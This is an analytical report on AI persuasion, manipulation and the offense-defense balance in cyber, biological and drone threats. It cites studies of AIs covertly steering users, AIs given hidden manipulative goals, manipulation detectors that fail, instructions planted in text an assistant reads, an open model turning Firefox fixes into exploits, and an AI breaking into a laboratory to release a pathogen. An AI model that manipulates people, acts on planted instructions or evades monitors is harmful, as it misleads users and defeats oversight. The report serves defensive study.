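A rule that blocks false statements would not stop an AI from misleading people with true ones. Suppose four of twenty trials of a drug found a benefit and sixteen found none. An AI working for the manufacturer could describe the four successful trials accurately and never mention the others. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but the patient would come away with a false belief. A stricter rule could require all the relevant evidence, but someone would have to decide what is relevant, and on political questions people often disagree about that as much as about the conclusion.

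Now suppose another AI correctly tells a man that the herbal remedy he trusts does not treat his cancer. It presents the evidence fairly and answers his objections for an hour, until his beliefs have changed a great deal and he reluctantly agrees to see an oncologist. A rule against unwelcome messages, or against messages that change people's minds too much, would block this AI. Such a rule might still allow the manufacturer's AI, since patients like to hear that a drug works.

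The two AIs differ in how they chose their evidence, which may not show in the text of either conversation. People can write a specification for a program before anyone runs it. The equivalent specification for belief would be that people end up believing what the evidence supports, but nobody can check that without first settling the question under discussion.

Many experts separate manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness, from rational persuasion with honest arguments. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to tell them apart in practice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) ran into this problem when the team tried to label manipulative tactics in 100 replies from an AI they had instructed to manipulate people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers agreed at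 0.35 to 0.49, and an AI classifier agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11.

Some claims can be checked by clear rules. Software can check whether a link leads to a bank's real website, or whether a quotation appears in the speech it is attributed to. Many scams depend on such claims, so the problem is worst in disputes about evidence and judgment.

### Identity, provenance and procedure

People can also check who sent a message without judging what it says. A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key, which makes it much harder to impersonate a minister or a relative. Buterin wants people to use a cryptographic proof based on a digital passport to show that they are a unique citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are. A forum that allowed one account per proof would stop a single operator from posing as 10,000 voters, though not from paying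 real voters to lend their accounts.

Provenance records show where a picture or recording came from. Cameras can sign their footage, and AI systems can put hidden watermarks in their output. Signing is sturdier, because skilled attackers can remove watermarks, especially from the output of models they run themselves. Neither method shows whether genuine footage is misleading. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, visible warning labels raised viewers' accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7 to only 21.6 percent.

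Institutions can also set rules for how decisions are made. A bank can require employees to call customers back on a known number before making a large transfer, and a government can require two signatures and a month's delay before an irreversible act. Such rules work even if an AI has completely convinced the employee, but they fail if it also convinces the people who can change or ignore them.

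### How far AI conversations move people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI that argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion 11.8 points further than in a control group.

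Supplying facts worked better than using psychological tactics. An instruction to provide information made the AI 27 percent more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade, while tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point. The instruction to provide information also made some models less accurate, and the share of GPT-4o's claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. But false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model told to invent facts became no more convincing. Fact-checking could therefore remove many errors and still leave most of the AI's persuasive power.

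*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and chose the issues themselves.

| Persuader | Average shift toward the assigned view |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
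| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 13.9 points |

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers limited it. A parliament could limit the speed and length of what any AI system says to its members without having to judge the content. That would remove about 30 percent of the persuasive effect and leave an AI as persuasive as a coached champion.

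Listeners were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Persuasion also affected behavior, not just opinions. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants were asked to sign a real petition.

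Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. A month's delay before an irreversible decision would therefore let more than half of a single conversation's effect fade, but it would do little against an AI that kept talking to the decision-makers throughout the month.

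### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it for tasks such as planning trips. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

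The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open argument with a chatbot at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert campaign would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up, and 40 percent of targeted users never saw it mentioned. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about 0.07. A passing remark is much weaker than a long argument full of evidence. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

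The result is reassuring about one method of mass persuasion. Velez and colleagues changed only their chatbot's instructions and kept it restrained to avoid suspicion, but a company could also train a model to persuade. They suggest that independent auditors could regularly send a chatbot the same questions and look for changes, since covert steering has to appear somewhere in its answers. Such audits would detect a shift across millions of conversations much more easily than an attempt to persuade one official.

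### The same method can correct false beliefs

AI conversations can also lead people toward the truth. In an experiment with 2,190 people that Bengio and colleagues summarize, three exchanges with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. *Just the Facts* (2026) attributes such effects mainly to relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence. The conversations still worked when researchers disclosed the AI's aim or halved the length of its replies, and a single tailored message also worked. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends the approach to theories that emerge after major events, when there may be little evidence to cite.

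AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that it can also talk people into them. Both uses rely on material that looks like relevant evidence. Making people generally harder to persuade would therefore protect some true beliefs but also preserve some false ones.

### Warnings and inoculation

A short warning can still help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers and users can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut attitude change by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent) without significantly reducing trust in AI. If the warning worked as well against the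 strongest AI in the 2026 comparison, that AI would still be about as persuasive as a professional canvasser.

Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also weakens helpful persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, the debunking conversations still worked when participants were told the AI's aim. This is somewhat encouraging, but those participants may not have been told that the AI might select its evidence.

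More detailed warnings work better in experiments than they would in practice. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Some saw an interface that identified the AI's tactics and goals during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78 percent less toward the hidden goal. The interface took the tactics from the manipulating AI's own plan, which no real attacker would provide. The team had given up on inferring the tactics from the text after its classifier failed.

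*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) used a working classifier that looked for five behaviors, such as flattery and favoring particular brands. Immediate alerts reduced the rate at which people followed manipulative recommendations from 72 to 54 percent. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each alert had a significant effect. The trial had only 150 participants in five groups, so a larger one could easily produce different results. Four out of five participants never flagged a manipulative message, which suggests that alerts can change what people do without teaching them to recognize manipulation.

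Inoculation exposes people to weakened examples of a bad argument to prepare them to resist stronger ones, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Viewers who took a short test afterwards were about 5 percentage points better at recognizing the techniques.

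The wider evidence is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, training against emotional manipulation helped people spot the technique, but it helped them judge what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

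Follow-up experiments with videos and games have generally found that the protection also weakens over weeks or a few months unless people get reminders. An AI that carefully selects true statements may use none of the techniques the training covers.

### Separate information systems, notes and markets

Most of Buterin's proposals try to improve people's information environment rather than make individuals harder to persuade. In *My response to AI 2027*, he welcomes the breakup of the internet into many separate information systems, since an attacker who captures one of them does not reach everyone. This benefit depends on the systems being independent, but a capable AI could take part in all of them at once, and communities that rely on the same model for summaries and answers share its biases. Separation also makes it harder for corrections to spread.

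Community Notes publishes a contributor's note on a misleading post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This prevents a faction from publishing notes merely by outnumbering its opponents. But because the rule does not define truth, a note based on a false belief that both sides share would pass.

Agreement across political lines takes time and often never comes. Analyses of X's public data up to 2025 found that only about one in ten proposed notes ever appeared, often many hours after the post. A note cuts later reposts by nearly half, but most reposts have usually happened before it appears. If three-quarters of reposts come before the note, halving the rest reduces the total by only an eighth. Notes also cover only public posts. Other people can't correct what a chatbot tells someone in private, because they never see it.

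Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and the price of a bet gives a rough probability. They reward people for being right instead of for sounding convincing. Buterin admits that few people trade on most questions, and suggests that AI traders could make up for the lack of traders. The questions also need clear answers within a reasonable time, and a market on whether AI will cause human extinction could never pay the people who bet that it would.

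### A personal AI that takes the user's side

Buterin's most ambitious proposal is an AI that runs on the user's own device and is loyal to them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone for scams and rumors. Buterin wants people facing a superhuman persuader to have help from an analyzer that is only "slightly less" intelligent.

Using an assistant makes sense for claims that can be checked. A person cannot look up 37 claims during a short conversation, but an assistant can, which would remove much of the persuading AI's advantage in speed. Omissions are harder to catch. The assistant would have to find the sixteen missing trials to expose the drug company's AI, and a more capable persuader could choose omissions that the assistant would not look for.

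An example in Buterin's 2023 essay shows how much resistance to persuasion depends on the gap in ability between the persuader and the target. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and thought they could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. An adviser only slightly more capable than the child, such as a nine-year-old, would not help the child much.

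An assistant can also raise false alarms. Suppose one message in 20 is manipulative, and the assistant flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it flags 45 manipulative and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are wrong. Users might start to ignore the warnings or distrust honest sources. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which faulty monitoring steered people away from accurate content.

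It is not even clear what loyalty would require of an assistant. An assistant loyal to the cancer patient's wishes would shield him from the AI trying to persuade him to see an oncologist, while one loyal to his interests would have to overrule him. Bengio and colleagues warn that training models on user feedback may reward them for manipulating users, so people may like an assistant that doesn't protect them.

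Finally, someone could manipulate the assistant itself. Running it locally keeps a company from secretly changing it later, but whoever trained the model could already have given it a hidden bias. A persuader could also plant instructions in the text the assistant reads. If millions of people rely on the same assistant, it becomes a better target than any newspaper. Using several assistants from different developers would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

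Buterin doubts that everyone could have such tools soon. If the decisive events happen within a few years, he would first protect politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies. They would be the attackers' main targets, they can combine an assistant with strict procedures, and protecting them is more practical than protecting whole populations. According to Bengio and colleagues, people who know AI well are as likely to be deceived as other people, so knowledge alone won't protect them.

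### What the experiments imply about stronger AI

The measured trends do not point to a sudden leap in AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.6 points of persuasion. Changes in how developers refine a model after its main training can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o from the same period of scaling differed by 3.5 points. The newer models in the 2026 comparison averaged 13.9 points, not far above the 11.8 points for the best standard model a year earlier, although the issues tested were different.

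These estimates come from systems that persuade in familiar ways, by presenting many facts quickly. A much more capable AI might find a better method. The estimates also don't show what an AI could do if it had been someone's companion for years or controlled most of what they read. The participants had little at stake, and officials might resist harder when a mistake could be catastrophic.

Average effects are also a poor guide to attacks that need to persuade only one person. If each of 50 employees has a 2 percent chance of giving in, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If the company instead puts them in 25 fixed pairs and requires both members of a pair to approve the action, the chance that both members of any pair give in falls to about 1 percent. This safeguard doesn't require the company to judge anyone's beliefs, but its benefit disappears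 if the AI can get the first employee to persuade the second.

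## Where defense stays behind offense

Attackers would keep some advantages even if every filter, proof and chip worked as designed. They choose where and when to strike, and a virus copies itself without further effort from them. Much of the disagreement about d/acc concerns how far defenders can offset these advantages, and whether they have to do so in every domain.

### One gap among several pathways

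Suppose a society faces five pathways by which someone could cause a final harm, and its defenses block each with 95 percent probability. If attackers try each pathway once and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack gets through is about 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5). To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the defenses would have to block each pathway with 99.8 percent probability. If a single shared weakness caused every failure, the chance would be only 5 percent, but all five defenses would fail together.

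The weakest defense matters most. Suppose four of the defenses each stop 99 percent of attempts and the fifth stops only half. One attempt on each pathway then has a 52 percent chance of at least one success. Making the four strong defenses perfect lowers this only to 50 percent, but raising the weak one to 95 percent lowers it to 9 percent. An attacker who can compare the defenses will target the weak one. Funders who keep improving a defense because it already works well may therefore add very little safety.

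The same arithmetic can help defenders, because an attacker has to complete every step of a pathway. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. One argument for the attackers is that they need only one success, and its counterpart is that they must get past all the defenses on the way. An intruder may have to slip through a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program and send data out without triggering an alarm. If an attack has to pass five independent barriers that each stop only half of all attempts, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. Heartbleed was so damaging because the servers that answered strangers' requests also held the secrets, which left attackers almost nothing else to get past.

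Lohn concludes that the domain is too varied for a single verdict on whether AI will help offense or defense. In one of his examples, a defender's AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while an inferior attacking AI finds a thousand. The attacker still has a way in unless the defender's million include all of that thousand.

### What changes when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance changes as both sides spend more. People often describe it as a fixed ratio, such as the old military rule that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go around it, but a wall along the whole border may be very hard to pass. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the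 gap in 1940. France might have done better if both countries had twice the resources.

Their model of software is similar. A program has N undiscovered flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort:

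| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

More effort helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, because the flaws run out. The model therefore supports both the fear that AI bug-finding will make software less safe for a while and the hope that it will eventually make software much safer.

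The model leaves out new flaws, but real defenders have to find flaws faster than developers create them. It also counts every flaw the defender finds as fixed, which the backlog from Project Glasswing shows is far too optimistic. If both sides find eight of the ten flaws but the defender fixes only two, the attacker will have 6.4 usable flaws on average instead of 1.6. However, both sides' automated tools may find many of the same flaws, which would leave the attacker with fewer that the defender has missed.

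More investment favors defense in the end only if defenders can cover every point of attack and block attacks at any point they fully cover. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not model pathogens, but these conditions may explain why some biological defenses are more promising than others. A country could in principle clean the air in all its buildings, because their number is finite, but it could never stockpile a vaccine against every pathogen an attacker might choose or design.

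### Missile defense and nuclear weapons

Missile defense fails the second condition. Suppose a defender divides D interceptors evenly among A incoming missiles, and each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target. The number of missiles that get through is then A × (1 − P)^(D/A). With two interceptors per missile and P at 80 percent, 4 percent get through. If both sides spend ten times as much, ten times as many missiles hit, such as 40 out of 1,000 instead of 4 out of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could fill the sky with enough interceptors to close every gap, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

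*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends spreading defense-dominant technology widely and restricting offense-dominant technology that could cause a catastrophe. The restricted group includes AI that can help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. The paper's main historical precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983 and which was supposed to make nuclear missiles obsolete by intercepting them. The program cost a great deal and never came close to producing an impenetrable shield.

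The precedent is convincing for nuclear weapons, since the 4 percent that got through could still destroy several cities. It is weaker for the defenses at the center of d/acc, such as clean air and verified software, because their economics differ from those of missile defense. An interceptor can be used only once, so each new missile requires another. A software fix protects every computer that installs it, and an air filter that has caught one virus can catch the next at almost no extra cost.

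A partial shield can even make nuclear war more likely. Suppose a country has 200 interceptors, enough to assign two to each of 100 missiles, and its rival has 1,000 missiles. If the rival fires all of them, the shield barely matters. But if the country strikes first and destroys 900, its shield stops all but four of the remaining 100. The shield is therefore most useful to the country if it attacks first, and the rival, knowing this, may build more missiles or decide to fire sooner. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay critical of what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", names anti-missile systems as an example of a destabilizing defensive technology.

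Nuclear weapons have favored offense since 1945, and no defense has changed that. Governments have relied mainly on deterrence by punishment, along with treaties and some luck. D/acc can make a nuclear war more survivable through sturdier infrastructure, but it offers no way to stop the missiles.

### Defending all the time

An attacker can prepare for years and strike once, while the defense has to work on whichever day the attacker chooses. A system that runs 99 percent of the time is off for nearly four days a year. An attacker who can't tell when it is off has a 1 percent chance of striking during that time, but one who can watch it and wait will nearly always succeed. Even without an attacker, a short lapse can be enough to cause harm, as it was when Altona's water filter froze.

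Hardening addresses this problem better than detection and response do, because it needs maintenance but not constant alertness. Failed attempts also hurt attackers more than it might seem. Lohn points out that they can expose an intruder's methods, and that defenders, who greatly outnumber attackers, share what they learn. Terrorists who try repeatedly to make a weapon give the police more chances to find them.

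Hendrycks and colleagues consider old infrastructure the hardest part of cyber defense. Power and water companies often cannot install fixes because their systems must run without interruption, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the outdated version. Known flaws can go unfixed for years or decades, and a damaged transformer may take years to replace.

People can change this delay, unlike the mathematics of missile defense. An operator who cannot update an old controller can often put a well-protected device between it and the network, or disconnect it altogether. Defenders can also limit the damage an intruder could do, and Lohn gives manual controls and paper ballots as examples. He warns that replacing human operators with AI could remove this protection if nobody remembers how to run the system by hand. These measures are expensive, and a country has thousands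 of utilities. The attacker's advantage in infrastructure therefore comes largely from decisions about money and maintenance.

### Pathogens that copy themselves

The case for pessimism is stronger in biology. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that one study suggests offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may tilt the balance further. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Casey Aveggio and three colleagues published in 2025 at RAND, a policy research institute. Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes its findings:

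| Asymmetry | Who benefits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Attacker | Pathogens multiply faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines |
| Cost | Attacker | A pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and defenses cost billions |
| Range of threats | Attacker | There are over 1,500 known human pathogens, and the attacker needs only one |
| Tolerance for failure | Attacker | Attackers can try again, but one failure of defense could be a global catastrophe |
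| Access to tools and knowledge | Defender | Defenders have more money and can work openly |

These judgments are qualitative, and tallying them as four against one would be misleading because one asymmetry may matter more than the others combined. The RAND researchers expect the defenders' only advantage to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to obtain.

The argument from spread is strongest against vaccines and drugs, which arrive after the pathogen. Barriers already in place can lower the reproduction number (R). At an R of 0.8, an attacker who infected 1,000 people would cause about 5,000 cases in total. That would still be a terrible attack, but the outbreak would not keep growing. Turner lists air and surface disinfection among the ways to shift the balance toward defense, so the RAND diagnosis supports investment in clean air more than it refutes d/acc.

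General barriers also partly solve the problem of too many threats. Someone who can choose among 1,500 pathogens may still need to buy synthetic DNA, which a limited number of companies make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends screening DNA orders worldwide for this reason, to give defenders an advantage early in the supply chain. The barrier fails if even one supplier refuses to screen, or if attackers can make the DNA themselves.

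Defenders can succeed even when an attack costs far less than the defense. A $10 billion program would cost tens of thousands of times as much as a $300,000 attack, which makes biology clearly offense-dominant. But $10 billion is only about a hundredth of a percent of the world's annual output, and governments already outspend terrorists many times over. D/acc needs defenses that societies can afford, even if they cost more than the attack. The cost ratio matters more if the attacker is a state or a powerful AI that can pay for hundreds of attempts.

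### Mirror life

Some possible organisms, such as mirror bacteria, would get around most of these defenses. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. Hendrycks and colleagues say such bacteria would be very hard to create, and report that leading researchers have urgently called for a halt to work on them.

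Scientists also worry that mirror bacteria could grow in soil and water and infect animals and plants. Lowering the reproduction number among people would then not be enough to stop the bacteria from spreading. A HEPA filter would catch a mirror bacterium as easily as an ordinary one of the same size, so well-filtered buildings would give people some protection, but nobody can filter farmland or rivers. The damage might also be irreversible.

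The best place to interrupt this pathway is before anyone creates the organism. Nobody has created it yet, and doing so would take years of specialized research, so an agreement among scientists, funders and governments could cover most of the people capable of it. Such an agreement would be a form of precaution, which Marchant and Stevens recommend for serious and irreversible risks. Hardening would help little if the agreement failed.

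### Small armed drones

Armed drones could make ordinary public life very expensive to protect, even though they could not cause human extinction by themselves. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a scenario in which an attacker sends millions of cheap drones against an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Defensive drones can hover around a target and stop several attackers in turn, so defenders have a better chance of covering every approach than they do against missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and they expect larger swarms to help attackers at first.

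A ship is also much easier to surround with defenses than a city. If a city holds 1,000 public gatherings a week, an attacker needs only enough drones to overwhelm the guards at one, while the defenders must pay for guards at all 1,000 or be able to move guards between gatherings very quickly. Better engineering can make defensive drones cheaper, but the attacker's drones will probably become cheaper too.

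Cheap weapons can help an invaded country defend itself. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that Ukraine had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy of its own. But he was wary of speeding up military technology, because people who build weapons for one war have little control over who uses them in the next.

### Defensive research that helps attackers

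Work on defense can also produce tools and knowledge that attackers can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI research meant to improve resilience may inadvertently make risks worse, for example by producing tools that find software flaws. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) describes the same problem for weapons of mass destruction, where AI can improve detection and crisis response but also help states and terrorists build more sophisticated weapons.

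One possible answer is to limit access to the most dangerous results. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a proposal to build large biological datasets for curing diseases but let only legitimate scientists use the parts most open to misuse. Open tools and data from universities are a greater concern than those of drug companies, which already keep much of their data private. Restrictions could slow science, however, and someone has to decide who gets access, as with Anthropic's rules on cyber tools.

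The problem is much smaller for some defenses than for others. A detailed study of how viruses evade immunity could help someone design a virus that does so, but a better fan for an air filter is of almost no use to an attacker. Proof checkers and memory protection are also hard to turn into weapons, whereas a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Funders who worry about misuse therefore have a good reason to favor barriers over research on the threats themselves.

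### Whether strong domains can compensate for weak ones

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defenses can be good enough in every domain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to build the means to halt dangerous AI development. They expect that, without strong government intervention, advanced AI will eventually reach terrorists. Threats of retaliation will not stop terrorists who are willing to die, so society must be able to block every weapon of mass destruction that AI makes available. Barnett and Scher call this "a very strong requirement". They accept that d/acc may avoid some risks but consider relying on it reckless.

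The list of weapons to block is somewhat shorter if it includes only those that could cause irrecoverable failure. Small drones would probably drop off, while engineered pathogens and mirror life would stay. But nobody can write the full list in advance, because AI may help invent weapons that no one has thought of, and nobody can build a specific barrier against an unknown weapon. This part of Barnett and Scher's argument is very hard to answer. They suggest that strict controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies would make d/acc more viable, though this would require far more government involvement.

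In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin said that defense does not have to win in every domain, because defense-dominant domains can compensate for those that favor offense. Cannon made castles useless, for example, but he thought it unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. Including nuclear weapons in the comparison strengthens the case that it does.

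Societies could also survive the losses that cannon caused. Cities fell, and over the following decades engineers designed lower, thicker walls that could withstand bombardment. A society can make up for its defeats over time if it survives them. When it faces a harm it cannot recover from, its safety depends on the most dangerous pathway, because strong defenses elsewhere don't stop an attack that bypasses them.

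Stronger defense in one domain can increase the danger in another. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* describes a hypothetical country that builds impenetrable walls along its borders. A neighbor has secretly stockpiled contagious biological weapons but has never used them, because the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls would keep the disease from spreading back, which makes an attack more attractive. Clean air could have a similar effect if only some countries had it, since a government whose buildings were protected would have less to fear from releasing a pathogen abroad. This is a reason to spread such defenses widely.

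Partial progress may not help in conflicts between states either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defense has a large advantage. They are worst off when offense has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to deter attacks and any war is also large. Moving from a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave them worse off. This result applies to states that can deter each other, not to a lone terrorist.

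A strong defense in one domain can compensate for a weak one in another when an attack has to pass through both. An AI without a body might have to break into a laboratory's computers or persuade someone to work for it before it could release a pathogen. In the first case, secure software would help protect people against disease. Suppose software defenses stop 90 percent of attempts to take over the laboratory's equipment, and biological defenses stop half of the outbreaks that would follow. An AI that has to break in would succeed 5 percent of the time, but a person with the same plan who already works in the laboratory would succeed half the time, no matter how good the software is.

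## Whether hardening can be deployed in time

Installing a defense everywhere an attacker could strike usually takes longer than inventing it. Bank cards with chips were in use in France decades before most American shops accepted them. HEPA filters, reusable respirators and verified kernels exist, but most buildings, workers and computers still lack them. D/acc therefore depends on how fast people can install defenses and how soon attackers get AI as capable as the defenders'.

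### How quickly equipment turns over

Adding a defense costs least when the owner is already replacing the equipment. The table uses rough equipment lifetimes for rich countries. It assumes that owners replace the same number of items every year and that every replacement includes the new defense.

| Equipment | Typical life | Replaced within six months | Replaced within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
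| Phones | 4 years | 13% | All |
| Servers | 6 years | 8% | 83% |
| Industrial controllers | 15 years | 3% | 33% |
| Ventilation systems | 20 years | 2.5% | 25% |
| Buildings | 100 years | 0.5% | 5% |

Owners vary widely in how long they keep equipment, and some factories run the same controllers for 30 years. Replacement also can't begin until the improved product is on sale, and nobody sells a server with a CHERI processor yet. If chipmakers started selling these processors in 2028 and every server bought from then on had one, the last unprotected servers would retire in about 2034.

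Owners can move faster by adding defenses to what they already have. A school can buy portable air cleaners within weeks, and an electrician can hang ultraviolet lamps in an old building. Money, factory output and labor then limit the pace. Suppose a country has six million commercial and public buildings, roughly the number in the United States, and a crew can equip one building a week. Finishing within a year would take about 120,000 crews, and finishing within five years about 24,000. A government could organize this work, but not in the middle of an outbreak.

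### Patching delays and trailing-edge organizations

Hardening software is often easy for well-run companies, because copying a fix costs almost nothing. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, focus on the others, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". These rely on old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

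Writing the fix is rarely what takes the time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says that makers fixed about 97 percent of its discoveries within its 90-day deadline, counting extensions. The long delays come afterwards, as three well-known cases show:

- Microsoft released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017. The attack still hit hundreds of thousands of computers, caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted British hospitals.
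- Equifax, an American credit agency, learned of a critical flaw in March 2017 and patched most of its systems within days, but overlooked one old web application. Intruders got in through it in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans.
- Websites could fix Heartbleed quickly. Owners of industrial control systems with the same flaw had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its software, and some manufacturers no longer existed.

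Equifax had known about its weakness. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory of the company's systems and automatic patching, but managers missed the deadlines they had set. Murphy and Stone point out that many such organizations escape harm because there are too few skilled attackers to target them all. AI removes this protection by doing the skilled attackers' work. If a wave of attacks persuades all the companies with neglected systems to invest in security at once, they will compete for the same scarce staff, and rebuilding their systems may still take years.

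AI also helps these defenders. For example, it could have kept the inventory that Equifax lacked. But every company's network is different, so each company has to pay for its own installation and testing. AI models have become much better at programming since the paper appeared in August 2025, which makes the coding cheaper, but a water company still has to test an update on pumps that it cannot easily switch off.

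Meanwhile, attackers need less time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. The model used these changes to identify the flaws they fixed and build web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days.

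The team spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments before the attacks became that cheap, and about as much on similar attacks on Chrome that failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Still, if a company installs updates two weeks after release, an attacker who needs two days to prepare has at least twelve days to get in. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship.

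### Toner's adaptation window

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in Rising Tide's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that defenders have limited time to prepare. This adaptation window, which she calls a "buffer", opens when a dangerous AI ability first appears and closes when the ability becomes widely available.

The argument rests on two cost trends. Training the best current model becomes more expensive every year, but reproducing any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper. An ability that once required a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can monitor the few companies at the frontier, but preventing one particular ability from spreading requires more intrusive controls every year. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium,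 until inspectors had to monitor everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

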